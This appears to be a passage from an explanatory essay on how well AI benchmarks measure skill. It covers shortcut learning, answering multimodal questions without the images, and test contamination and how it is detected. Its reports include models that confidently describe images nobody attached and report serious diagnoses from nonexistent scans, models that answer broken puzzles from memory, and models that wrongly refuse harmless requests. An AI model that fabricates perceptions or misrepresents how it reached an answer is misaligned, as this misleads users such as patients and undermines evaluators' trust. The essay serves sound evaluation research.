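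The museum comparison goes a little too far, because a sample can represent a whole it doesn't contain. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster can draw names at random from a list of voters. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for language understanding, so GLUE's builders could only choose tasks that seemed interesting and were available. A high score on such a collection supports claims about tasks like those in it. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks, but they object to calling the result "general".

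### How benchmark builders support their claims

ImageNet and GLUE are famous cases and might be unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to give a broader view of current practice. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then narrowed them to 522, of which 29 experts kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what the builders wanted to measure, where they got their items, how they marked the answers and what they concluded.

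| What the builders did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Took items only from sources that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Marked at least some answers by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
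| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so the definitions are weaker than the first row suggests. The source of the items matters because a ready-made set can have a hidden pattern. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success there would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

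They also examined GSM-8K in detail and judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math questions, though contamination had probably helped raise scores over time. They were less comfortable with treating those scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

These counts describe what builders did and reported, and a benchmark may measure its skill well even if nobody argued that it does. The reviewers' answers also involved judgement. Two reviewers read each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. Still, nearly half of the articles offered no evidence of validity, so people who rely on a published benchmark cannot assume that its builders checked the premises.

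### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the high scorers also seem to be more useful. Defenders of benchmarks have good reason to treat this as evidence of skill. If high scores came mainly from leaked questions, accidental clues and quirks of marking, the top models should often differ from one benchmark to another, because each benchmark has its own leaks and quirks.

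Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, used rank correlations to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks order the same models. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Because the agreement was so high, Epoch AI combined 39 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its basic form is

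expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The index makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even after individual benchmarks reach saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

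In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham found that a model's value on the single-scale index predicts its benchmark scores very closely. He called the main pattern the index doesn't explain "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain a set of correlations. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their correlations with it, so benchmarks that correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate with each other at 0.72. Researchers disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found one.

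This agreement counts against some rival explanations. If leaked answers had raised a model's score on only one benchmark, that score would stand out above its others. By Bayes' rule, repeated success is also stronger evidence than a single pass. A pass on one leaky exam, with its likelihood ratio of 1.5, raises a probability of 50% to only 60%. Passes on six such exams multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and raise the probability to 92%.

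That calculation assumes that unskilled candidates who pass one exam are no more likely than other unskilled candidates to pass the next. If the same trick works on all six, the probability stays at 60% after the five extra passes. Cronbach and Meehl similarly gave more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to successful predictions about similar ones.

### What correlations leave open

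Language models' scores on many exams could rise together for several reasons. A larger model trained on more text may be more capable in every subject, but that text may also include more past exam papers in each one. A developer that prepares its model for one famous benchmark may also prepare it for the others.

Rank correlations also don't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a mathematics benchmark and rank in the same order on a medical one, so the rank correlation is 1. If memorised answers contributed 20 points to every mathematics score, the scores without them would be 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, but the order would be the same and the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation can support the claim that one model is better than another, but it cannot show whether the better model can do mathematics.

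The correlation between benchmarks also depends on the range of models compared. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Among ten-year-olds, the relation would be much weaker. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly cautions that benchmarks spanning many years show higher correlations because "models separated by years differ on almost any task". Current models can still differ on benchmarks whose long-run correlation is high. The Epoch Capabilities Index correlates with nearly all the benchmarks, but this is not extra evidence because the index is calculated from them.

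A small difference in rank is even weaker evidence of a difference in skill. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They warn that the combined scores contain substantial measurement noise, so it is unclear when a difference in rank reflects a difference in capability.

The most direct test of what the correlations mean is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, dropped eight for technical reasons, and compared the rankings. They adapted a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. By this method, two tests of the same quality should agree even if their formats differ, and should agree more than two tests of different qualities that share a format.

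Capability benchmarks often failed the second requirement. Scores on "reasoning" benchmarks correlated with scores on "knowledge" benchmarks about as strongly as with scores on other "reasoning" benchmarks, and summarisation was the only capability label distinct from the others. Models that know more may also reason better, or models may be able to pass many "reasoning" tests by knowing things. The correlations fit both explanations, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out a general ability that might affect every score.

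Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) into three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Most of the difference between formats was between the benchmarks graded by a language model and the rest. The two formats with fixed answers were harder to tell apart, so the result is less worrying for someone comparing two mathematics tests that both use an answer key.

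The comparison can also show that a test is mislabelled. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias with items such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might say John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

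Scores don't always rise together, however. In tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to wrongly refuse more harmless ones. This suggests that newer or larger models don't automatically score higher on everything, which makes the agreement among capability benchmarks somewhat more informative.

### Scores and usefulness

Evidence from outside the tests would help more, because skill at taking tests cannot explain why a model is useful at work. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who both build benchmarks professionally, gave informed opinions rather than measurements of how far scores carry over to work outside the tests.

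Burnham is the more optimistic. He is confident that models that do well on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, can also answer similar questions. He also finds coding agents (models that carry out programming work over many steps) useful, even on tasks that don't obviously resemble those in benchmarks. He adds that companies may be training their models on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, the agents would be no less useful, but outsiders could easily overestimate how well they handle unfamiliar work.

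Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted much bigger economic effects than had occurred by the time models reached 50%. He had a similar complaint about GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks from many occupations, which he had understood as an early indicator of automation. Burnham replied that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, because the model receives the documents it needs and usually returns one document, whereas an employee works in much messier conditions. He thought high scores were good evidence that people could hand such tasks to models, and said models had become much better at written reports that would take him less than a day.

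The Remote Labor Index uses freelance jobs from Upwork and asks human graders whether the customer would probably have accepted the result. At one time, models scored close to the top of the scale on GDPval but nowhere near it on these freelance jobs. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, produced an unrecognisable blob. Both benchmarks consist of work that people are paid to do, but someone who had seen only the GDPval scores would have expected models to do much better on the freelance jobs.

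## Shortcuts: right answers for the wrong reasons

Shortcuts are one way a system can score well without the skill a test is meant to reveal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as rules for choosing answers that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small neural network (language models are also neural networks) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

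At least three rules fit the training pictures. A system could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most people would choose shape, but nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as "intended" depends on the observer.

### How shortcuts differ from memory and luck

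Shortcuts are hard to notice because, unlike memorised answers, they also work on new items that contain the same cue. Developers usually split a collection of items at random, train a system on one part and test it on the other. This test exposes a system that has only memorised the training items, but it may not expose one that relies on a shortcut, because both parts come from the same source and have the same common cues.

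Unlike a lucky guess, a shortcut works repeatedly. Its errors also follow a pattern, because they fall on items where the cue it relies on is missing or points to the wrong answer.

A legitimate rule of thumb can also fail. A doctor who treats a changing mole as suspicious will sometimes be wrong, but the rule still works in another clinic and with another camera, because the change is related to the disease.

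| What produces the answer | Same item again | New item with the cue | New item without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | chance | chance | chance |
| Memorised answer | right | chance | chance |
| Shortcut | usually right | usually right | chance or worse |
| Skill or sound rule of thumb | usually right | usually right | usually right |

### Why training produces shortcuts

Training rewards a system for using any feature that helps to predict the right answer, whatever the reason for the connection.

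Suppose developers train a system on 1,000 photographs of skin growths, 500 malignant and 500 benign. A ruler appears in 450 of the malignant pictures and 50 of the benign ones. A system that answers "malignant" whenever there is a ruler and "benign" otherwise is right about 450 growths of each kind, so it scores 90%. If somebody crops out the rulers, the same system calls every growth benign. It gets all 500 benign growths right and all 500 cancers wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

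The ruler can also keep a model from learning real medical knowledge. Suppose an irregular border gives the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the ruler. When the two cues disagree, the ruler is right 9 times for every 4 times the border is, so always following the ruler gives the best score. Checking the border as well doesn't improve that score and only justifies more confidence when the cues agree.

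More data from the same clinics may not help, because it would contain the same pattern of rulers. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common training objective for classifiers tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

These numbers are invented. Mitchell's brief account of the real skin-tumour classifier does not show how much of its accuracy depended on rulers.

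Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case. A system detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the system could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone. Its ability to identify hospitals makes a shortcut a more convincing explanation for the poor results than differences in equipment or patients, although the results alone would be consistent with either.

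### Two language tests from 2019

Some language benchmarks also contain shortcuts like the ruler. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a benchmark in which each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible missing assumptions. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system has to decide whether the argument assumes that other search engines redirect to Google or that they don't. The second assumption is correct, because people would have no real choice if every other search engine redirected to Google.

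BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, reached 77% in its best run, while untrained people averaged 80%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the items seemed to require world knowledge that nobody had supplied, so they began looking for words that might give away the answers.

The strongest cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two options contained it, and that option was correct 61% of the time. A system that followed this cue and guessed on the remaining items would score about 57% over the whole benchmark. On the items Niven and Kao used for testing, the cue was right only 52% of the time, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's 77%. They suggest that BERT combined many weaker cues.

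To check, Niven and Kao trained and tested BERT on the options alone, without the claim or the reason. BERT still reached 71%, even though it had no argument to complete. They attribute the other six points of its 77% score to further cues in the claims and reasons. This attribution is shaky because it adds up the best results from sets of 20 runs. In the median run, BERT did worse with the reason and the options (57%) than with the options alone (68%).

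Their second experiment is more persuasive. They added a copy of every item with the claim reversed, which also reverses the right answer. For example, when the claim is reversed to say that Google is a harmful monopoly, the argument needs the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each option is now correct in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording alone can't indicate whether it is correct. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

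Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". This fairly describes a model trained on this benchmark's 1,210 training items, but it is little evidence of what a language model could learn from better training data.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system might get this right by understanding who paid whom, or simply because all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Word matching would also lead it to conclude, wrongly, that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

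They had reason to expect models to learn the cruder rule. They counted 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it in MNLI, a standard collection of nearly 400,000 training examples.

The HANS test has 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates. The second sentence always reuses words from the first, but it follows logically from the first in only half of the pairs. Some pairs reuse a continuous run of words. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", though it was the doctor who danced. Others reuse a whole clause. A system might wrongly conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

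Four models that had scored well on MNLI, including BERT, almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. They were nearly perfect on the pairs where it did, but in most cases they were right less than 10% of the time on the pairs where it didn't. Guessing would have given 50%.

To check whether the HANS sentences were just too confusing, McCoy and colleagues gave some of them to people. Crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. People found HANS harder than MNLI, but unlike the models, the crowd workers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair.

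McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-like pairs, an addition of about 8%. Most of the models now did very well on HANS. They might only have learned the templates, so the researchers ran another trial with some templates left out of the training. BERT handled some of the omitted templates but scored 0% on another. Much of the original failure therefore came from the training examples rather than from a limit on what the models could learn.

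BERT's score on MNLI itself barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Someone looking only at these scores could not have distinguished the model that relied heavily on matching words from the one that had largely stopped doing so.

The pattern is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but averaged 9.5% on the HANS pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised the HANS average to 54%, though results varied widely between runs, and lowered the MNLI score by about one point.

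BERT is tiny by current standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) provides weaker evidence about a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to do worse at inferences involving metaphor when the two sentences had fewer words in common. But the harder sets also tended to have longer sentences, so the comparison doesn't show that the difference in shared words was the cause.

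### Withholding part of the question

Niven and Kao's trial with the options alone is a partial-input control, in which the tester withholds a part of the question needed to use the skill. If the system still scores well above chance, there must be another way to get the answer.

Language inference tests ask whether a second sentence follows from a first. If the tester withholds the first sentence, a system should have to guess, and with three equally common labels it should score about 33%. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) applied this control to three Hebrew collections and reported scores between 41% and 58%, with a margin of error under four points on 708 items per collection. Collections in current use therefore still contain cues in the second sentence that hint at the label, years after researchers first found such cues in English.

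If a benchmark uses pictures, the tester can withhold them. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four versions of each item: the complete item, the picture and options without the question, the question and options without the picture, and the options alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) also reports trials without the picture and without the question, for a Polish benchmark.

A partial-input control tests the benchmark more directly than it tests the model. If a model scores 75% with the pictures and 50% without them, the pictures account for a gain of 25 points. On the items it can answer without the pictures, the model may ignore them when they are present, or it may use them even though it doesn't need them.

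### Diagram questions without the diagrams

Mitchell did not name the study behind the missing-diagram example she gave Quanta Magazine, but other experiments have found the same effect. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models from different companies only the text of questions from AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and sampled eight answers to each question. The models were right 66.7% of the time. On MMMU, which has college-level questions about images in many subjects, they were right 51.2% of the time without the images.

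*MMGist* gives two explanations for how a model can answer a question without the picture. Sometimes the wording of the question leaves only one plausible option. Other times the question is really about a fact, so a model that knows the fact doesn't need the picture.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a way to separate general knowledge from patterns peculiar to a test. They split a benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each part as the test. If training improves the model's score, the benchmark's answers follow patterns that a system can learn without any visual input.

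On VSI-Bench, which has spatial questions about videos, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. The builders had generated the questions from templates, and the answer to more than half of the counting questions was 2. Another benchmark, CV-Bench, had a similar flaw in its questions about which object was closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 questions that mentioned one.

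On MMMU, the same training made almost no difference. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues infer that GPT-4o relied mostly on prior knowledge.

The text-only model trained on answers from the benchmark itself, which a model under test should not do. Its score shows how much a system could exploit the benchmark's patterns, not how much any commercial model does. But a model can learn the same patterns from other questions made with the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought the model had become much better at understanding space.

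### Medical images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that could not process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model was a year older than the benchmark, so it had probably not seen the test questions before this training.

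This model was trained on over half a million questions in the benchmark's style and learned which answers usually go with which wording. The radiologists had no such training. The model's success shows that a system can top this benchmark without reading X-rays, but it doesn't show whether the models it beat were reading them.

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks and tested four leading models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual scores. The medical benchmarks tended to be the most vulnerable to being answered without images.

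These percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because they include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50% on average. A model that scored 80% with the images and 50% without them would keep 63% of its score by guessing alone. The paper also states that images always added less to a score than the models could get without them, but its own results include exceptions. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without the images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

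Even so, the scores without images are well above guessing. GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the MicroVQA questions correctly, and each question has five options.

The models seldom pointed out that the picture was missing. In a separate test with 200 questions about images that nobody had attached, leading models confidently described the image more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans and skin photographs, it often reported serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. A model's detailed description of an image is therefore poor evidence that the model used an image.

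GPT-5.1 generally did worse when testers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they just left the image out. Benchmark builders often tell models to guess in this way to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on additional patterns in the questions, but they say they have not identified the mechanism.

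A tester can also substitute the wrong image. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), an ordinary model answers whether it gets the right image, a blank one, or one of the right kind taken from another question. Extra training stopped the model from answering when the image was blank. The training worked less well on wrong images of the right kind, and it also made the model decline some questions that came with the right image.

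### Whether current models still do this

Models from late 2025 and early 2026 still showed this effect. Newer models need their own tests, but there is no reason to expect general progress to remove it, because the cues are in the questions and a model with more knowledge can answer more of them without the images. Brown and colleagues found that larger versions of one model did better on MMMU without the images, but not on VSI-Bench.

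Writing questions that require the image helps more. *VMMU* (2025) reports that 2,363 of the 2,548 questions in its Vietnamese benchmark, or 93%, do so. Models averaged about 66% on those questions, which they probably could not have done from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues found similar evidence in their study of mirages. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, this left 428 of 1,730 questions. With the images restored, the three models answered between 67% and 73% of these questions correctly. All three had failed on them using the text alone, so they must have drawn a good deal of information from the images.

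On MicroVQA, by contrast, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The second figure is not a reliable measure of its visual skill. With five options, at least one of three models guessing at random would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the filter would discard all of those. The score is also below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the filter kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

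### When a cue belongs to the skill

People use cues too. They recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, and a doctor who knows that a patient is 80 will judge an X-ray differently. If we count this as skill in people, it would be unfair to call it cheating when a machine does it.

Geirhos and colleagues note that people's judgements suffer much less than a network's when an object's usual surroundings are missing. A network that has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them may fail to recognise one on a beach, while a person may just take a moment longer.

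Whether a cue belongs to the skill also depends on the claim. The cue should hold across the whole range of tasks the claim covers, and using it should be part of the claimed ability. The patient's age meets both conditions if the claim is that a system can diagnose pneumonia, but it fails the second if the claim is that the system can read X-rays, however well age predicts the answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. The smell got them through the maze, but their success was not evidence of colour vision.

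Brown and colleagues give the question "How tall is the refrigerator?", asked about a video, as a borderline case. A model can answer it by knowing how tall refrigerators usually are. That answer might satisfy someone planning a kitchen, but it does not show that the model can judge height from a video, and it will be wrong if the refrigerator is unusually small.

The ruler fails both tests because it has nothing to do with the growth and predicts cancer only as long as photographers keep the same habits. If doctors tend to measure the growths that already worry them, the ruler also reveals a doctor's opinion, much as the questioner's face revealed the answer to Clever Hans. The system would then be least reliable for patients whom no doctor had examined.

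Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its success. The rule is sensible if "adequately" is read strictly. A critic who finds one telltale word has found a possible shortcut, but still has to show that it could produce the score. In the benchmark Niven and Kao studied, the word "not" could not explain BERT's score by itself, and only the test with reversed claims showed that BERT was relying entirely on cues.

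## Familiarity with the test and with material like it

A model can score well without the underlying skill if it saw the questions, or very similar material, before the test. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways this happens. Benchmark creators publish their questions on the web, where developers collect them as training data. Many benchmarks reuse text that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Testers send the questions to commercial models, whose owners may store them and train later models on them.

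None of this requires anyone to cheat. It also means that the question "Had the model seen the test?" seldom has a yes-or-no answer.

### Degrees of familiarity

Suppose a test includes the problem about two taps that separately fill a tank in three hours and six hours, and a model correctly answers that together they need two hours. What this answer shows about the model's skill depends on its training data.

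If the training data included this exact problem with its answer, success is hardly evidence of the skill.

Suppose instead that the training data had a problem about two painters who need three hours and six hours to paint a fence. The model has to recognise that the tank problem is the same, which takes some skill, but it can still copy the answer.

If the practice problem had taps that take four hours and twelve, the remembered answer, three hours, would be wrong on the test. The model would have to apply the same steps to the new numbers. Success would then show that it can solve two-tap problems, but not that it could have found the method itself. If the second pipe drained the tank, the model would have to change the method by subtracting the rates instead of adding them: 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, so the tank takes six hours to fill.

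A model may also have practised only the format, for example by answering thousands of multiple-choice questions on other subjects. This can raise its score even if it has learned nothing new about taps. The higher score is more accurate if the model used to lose marks for writing a paragraph where the marking program expected a letter. But the model may instead have learned a shortcut, such as choosing the kinds of options that test writers tend to make correct.

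Finally, the model may have read a textbook chapter on rates of work. Nobody would hold that against a student.

Most of the disagreement is about problems that need the same steps as those on the test, because one person can call them practice and another can call them a leak. Which description fits depends partly on the claim the score is used to support. Someone who only wants a model to solve two-tap problems has no reason to object if it has already seen similar ones.

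### How much leaked items add to a score

The effect of exact copies is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of the items that leaked, m the model's accuracy on the leaked items, and p its accuracy on the rest. Then

observed score = c × m + (1 − c) × p

If 30% of the items leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, its score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705, or 70.5%, which is 10.5 percentage points above its score on the items that didn't leak.

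Someone who sees only the 70.5% score cannot work out the model's accuracy on unleaked items without knowing what share of the items leaked. With the same 95% accuracy on leaked items, accuracy on the rest would be about 68% if a tenth of the items had leaked, but 46% if half had.

The formula also limits how much of a score a leak can explain. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 100 items, ten of which leaked. Even if it got all ten right from memory, it still answered 80 of the other 90 correctly, or about 89%.

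The calculation can be misleading because it assumes that the leaked items were no easier than the rest. If the model would have got 80% of them right without the leak, its overall score would have been 66%, so the leak would have added 4.5 points instead of 10.5. The calculation also assumes that seeing the leaked items did not help the model with the rest of the test, but recent experiments suggest that such exposure sometimes helps.

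### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items. Developers usually look for shared runs of text. OpenAI looked for 13 consecutive shared words when checking GPT-3, and for matching stretches of 50 characters when checking GPT-4.

Such a search can raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found matches that were only stock phrases, such as "could be a complete and accurate list of the", from a law-school admission test. That match suggests the training data included questions of this kind, but not necessarily the one in the test. A news article that appears in both the training data and the test may also be harmless if the test question is about something else.

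Copies that the usual filters miss, such as translations and paraphrases, are a bigger problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran published filters on pairs of a test item and a training example that call for the same solution in different words. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

Exact copies can get through as well. The same researchers searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. One of the datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results. The team has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

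Some developers now search their training data more thoroughly for overlap with the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. But only someone with the training data can make such a comparison. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues looked at the leading models of 30 developers and found that only nine came with either open training data or adequate figures on overlap with the tests.

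### Marker strings

Benchmark builders can make the search easier by putting a marker in their files, a long random string that should appear nowhere else. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced this practice in 2022. Developers can discard every training document that contains the marker. If a model can still reproduce the marker, it has almost certainly trained on such a document.

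*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as models that reproduce the BIG-bench marker. This does not prove that they trained on the test items, because people also put the marker in blog posts about testing AI. Training on a copy of the items without the marker would leave no sign of this kind.

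Google has chosen to remove text that contains benchmark questions rather than filter by marker. According to the post, this misses any benchmark Google did not think of. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger because it also catches questions people copied without the marker. Both points are sound, and the commenter would use both filters.

### Questioning the model

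An auditor without access to the training data has to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has seen the test. The crudest way is to ask the model to reproduce the questions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work reporting that some models can do this when given only the benchmark's name. A model that recites the questions has seen them, but a model may also have seen them and not recite them, either because it was taught not to reveal its training data or because it can recall the answers but not the questions.

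Some test items are broken and cannot be solved from the information they provide. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by the research group Transluce that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken hacking puzzles by producing answers it had memorised. Memory explains those results much better than skill does, though the finding does not show how the model solved the working puzzles.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more sensitive test. The order of the items in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the published file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, so such a model has a one in 120 chance of rating the published order highest.

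A real benchmark has far too many orders to try. Oren and colleagues therefore split the list into 50 blocks, shuffle the items within each block several dozen times, and calculate for each block

difference = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

If the differences are above zero more consistently than chance would allow, the model has probably trained on the published list.

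To check the method, they trained a model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that were included at least ten times and none of the three that were included once. Further trials put the detection threshold at about four copies. They then used the method to check four public models for contamination with eight benchmarks and found little sign of it. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of the models it tested.

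Missing a single copy may not matter much, because earlier research found that one copy barely raises a benchmark score. But the method needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide, and it can give false alarms if the items have a natural order, such as numbering. It also cannot detect paraphrases, or exact copies that somebody has shuffled.

### What a clean result means

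Auditors have developed many other methods, but some do poorly outside the laboratory. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods on 25 models and compared the results with what was known about the training data. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

One of the three methods compares a suspect benchmark with similar text that the model has definitely not seen. If the model predicts the benchmark better, the method reports contamination. It was right in 28 of 32 trials when the two sets of text were closely matched. Without a close match, an ordinary difference between the sets could be mistaken for a sign of exposure.

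A second method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model one example from a dataset makes it more confident about another. Examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar material and may lower it on memorised material. But CoDeC gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that the model had and had not trained on, so it could detect familiarity with the kind of material but not whether the model had trained on the test itself.

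The third method uses artificial text for the comparison, and needed more data than a typical benchmark provides.

A negative result is therefore ambiguous, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out. Either the benchmark is clean or the audit was too weak. They estimate the smallest leaked share that an audit would catch 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, as roughly

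smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √n)

where n is the number of items and e is the average difference between seen and unseen items on the detector's scale, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and the benchmark has 1,000 items, the smallest detectable share is about 16%. With 250 items it is 31%.

In the earlier example, a leak of 15% would add about five points to the score, and this audit would often miss it. The formula is only a rough guide, since it was unreliable in the researchers' own trials when the sample size it gave was small.

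Shihab and colleagues also planted test items in a small model's training data. Exact copies left the clearest trace, followed by paraphrases and then copies with shuffled words. So the easiest contamination to find is the kind that careful developers are most likely to have removed already.

### Items from after the cutoff

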